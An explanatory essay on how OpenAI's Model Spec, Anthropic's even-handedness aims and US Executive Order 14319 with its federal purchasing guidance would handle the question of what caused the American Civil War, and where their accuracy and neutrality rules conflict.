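OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the objective approach remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. Someone who calls the American Civil War the "War of Northern Aggression" should therefore get the same explanation of secession as anyone else, unless they ask for a Confederate one.

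The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The more detailed October 2025 wording is therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's aims. There, OpenAI wanted models to emphasise the positions "with the strongest scientific support" on factual questions. On subjects with several perspectives, it wanted them to give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

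The Civil War exposes a conflict in the last phrase. In 2011, more of the public accepted states' rights than slavery as an explanation for the war, although the evidence for it was much weaker. If "acceptance" means acceptance by specialists, the conflict mostly disappears, but the document doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. It also warns against "false neutrality", but only where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". To determine which rule applies, a model therefore first has to decide whether the states' rights explanation is a valid perspective.

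OpenAI was clearer about omission. Its list of ways to steer a user included "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and the company counted deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as a form of lying. One example is the question "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" An acceptable answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and China's censorship of the subject. An unacceptable one describes the square's monuments, its parades and the founding of the People's Republic there in 1949. Everything in the second answer could be true, but it would still be slanted by the choice of facts.

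Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of some older examples. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI illustrated its warning about false neutrality with the question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. A question on which specialists agree but the public is divided would have been more useful. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

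Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. When Anthropic announced its test, it wrote that it wanted Claude to be even-handed "when it comes to politics", and its products to treat opposing political viewpoints fairly and neither favour nor disfavour any ideology. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states a similar aim, that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction".

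A model that treats the cause of the Civil War as a political question, perhaps because its training data includes coverage of Nikki Haley's answer, may offer two sides, while one that treats it as a historical question is more likely to give the consensus. Neither company's statement about political bias establishes which approach is right.

### What the US government asks for

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both.

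The principle of truth-seeking requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers would have failed this requirement. The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

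Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to write these principles into new contracts and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. A May letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applies the guidance to the department's own purchases.

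Every vendor has to supply basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. An agency can also ask for the system prompts that set how a model handles information that is contradictory or open to interpretation, for the results of bias tests that use paired political prompts, and for features that make a model cite its sources. These would help it find some of the slants that an accuracy check misses. But Vought doesn't define historical accuracy or name anyone to settle disputes about it.

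### Where the rules would conflict

Suppose the National Park Service bought a chatbot for visitors to Fort Sumter, and someone asked it what caused the Civil War. Historical accuracy requires the chatbot to name slavery. An employee who considers that emphasis ideological could report the answer for violating neutrality, and another employee could report a two-sided answer as inaccurate. A vendor worried about its contract might prefer something like the answer written for all parties, which would be less likely to draw complaints from either employee but would also tell visitors less.

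Hidden instructions would cause a clearer conflict. In one of its 2025 examples, OpenAI let a developer tell a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, though it acknowledged that the user might not know this. It ruled out such instructions where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, if they introduced biases or omissions that stopped users forming informed opinions. A Confederate heritage group could probably still have built a chatbot for its own website that gives the states' rights explanation. A federal agency's vendor could not build that view into a chatbot unless users had asked for it or could readily see the instruction.

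Requests to argue one side raise a different problem. OpenAI wanted its models to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader if a user asked, and its sample answer begins by mentioning the millions of deaths his regime caused. Similarly, an essay arguing that the South fought for states' rights might begin with a sentence about the secession declarations, which cite slavery. Most historians would welcome that sentence, but if the model's essay arguing that slavery was the cause had no such caveat, the model could lose points for unequal treatment on a test with paired prompts.

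The rules are hardest to apply to the question of whether the Confederate cause was honourable. In 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to take no stance on most moral questions but to say clearly that slavery is wrong. Which rule applies depends on whether the Confederate cause was slavery, so a model has to answer that historical question first. A company supplying models to the federal government would also have to decide whether training a model to condemn the Confederacy encodes an ideological judgment or follows from historical accuracy.
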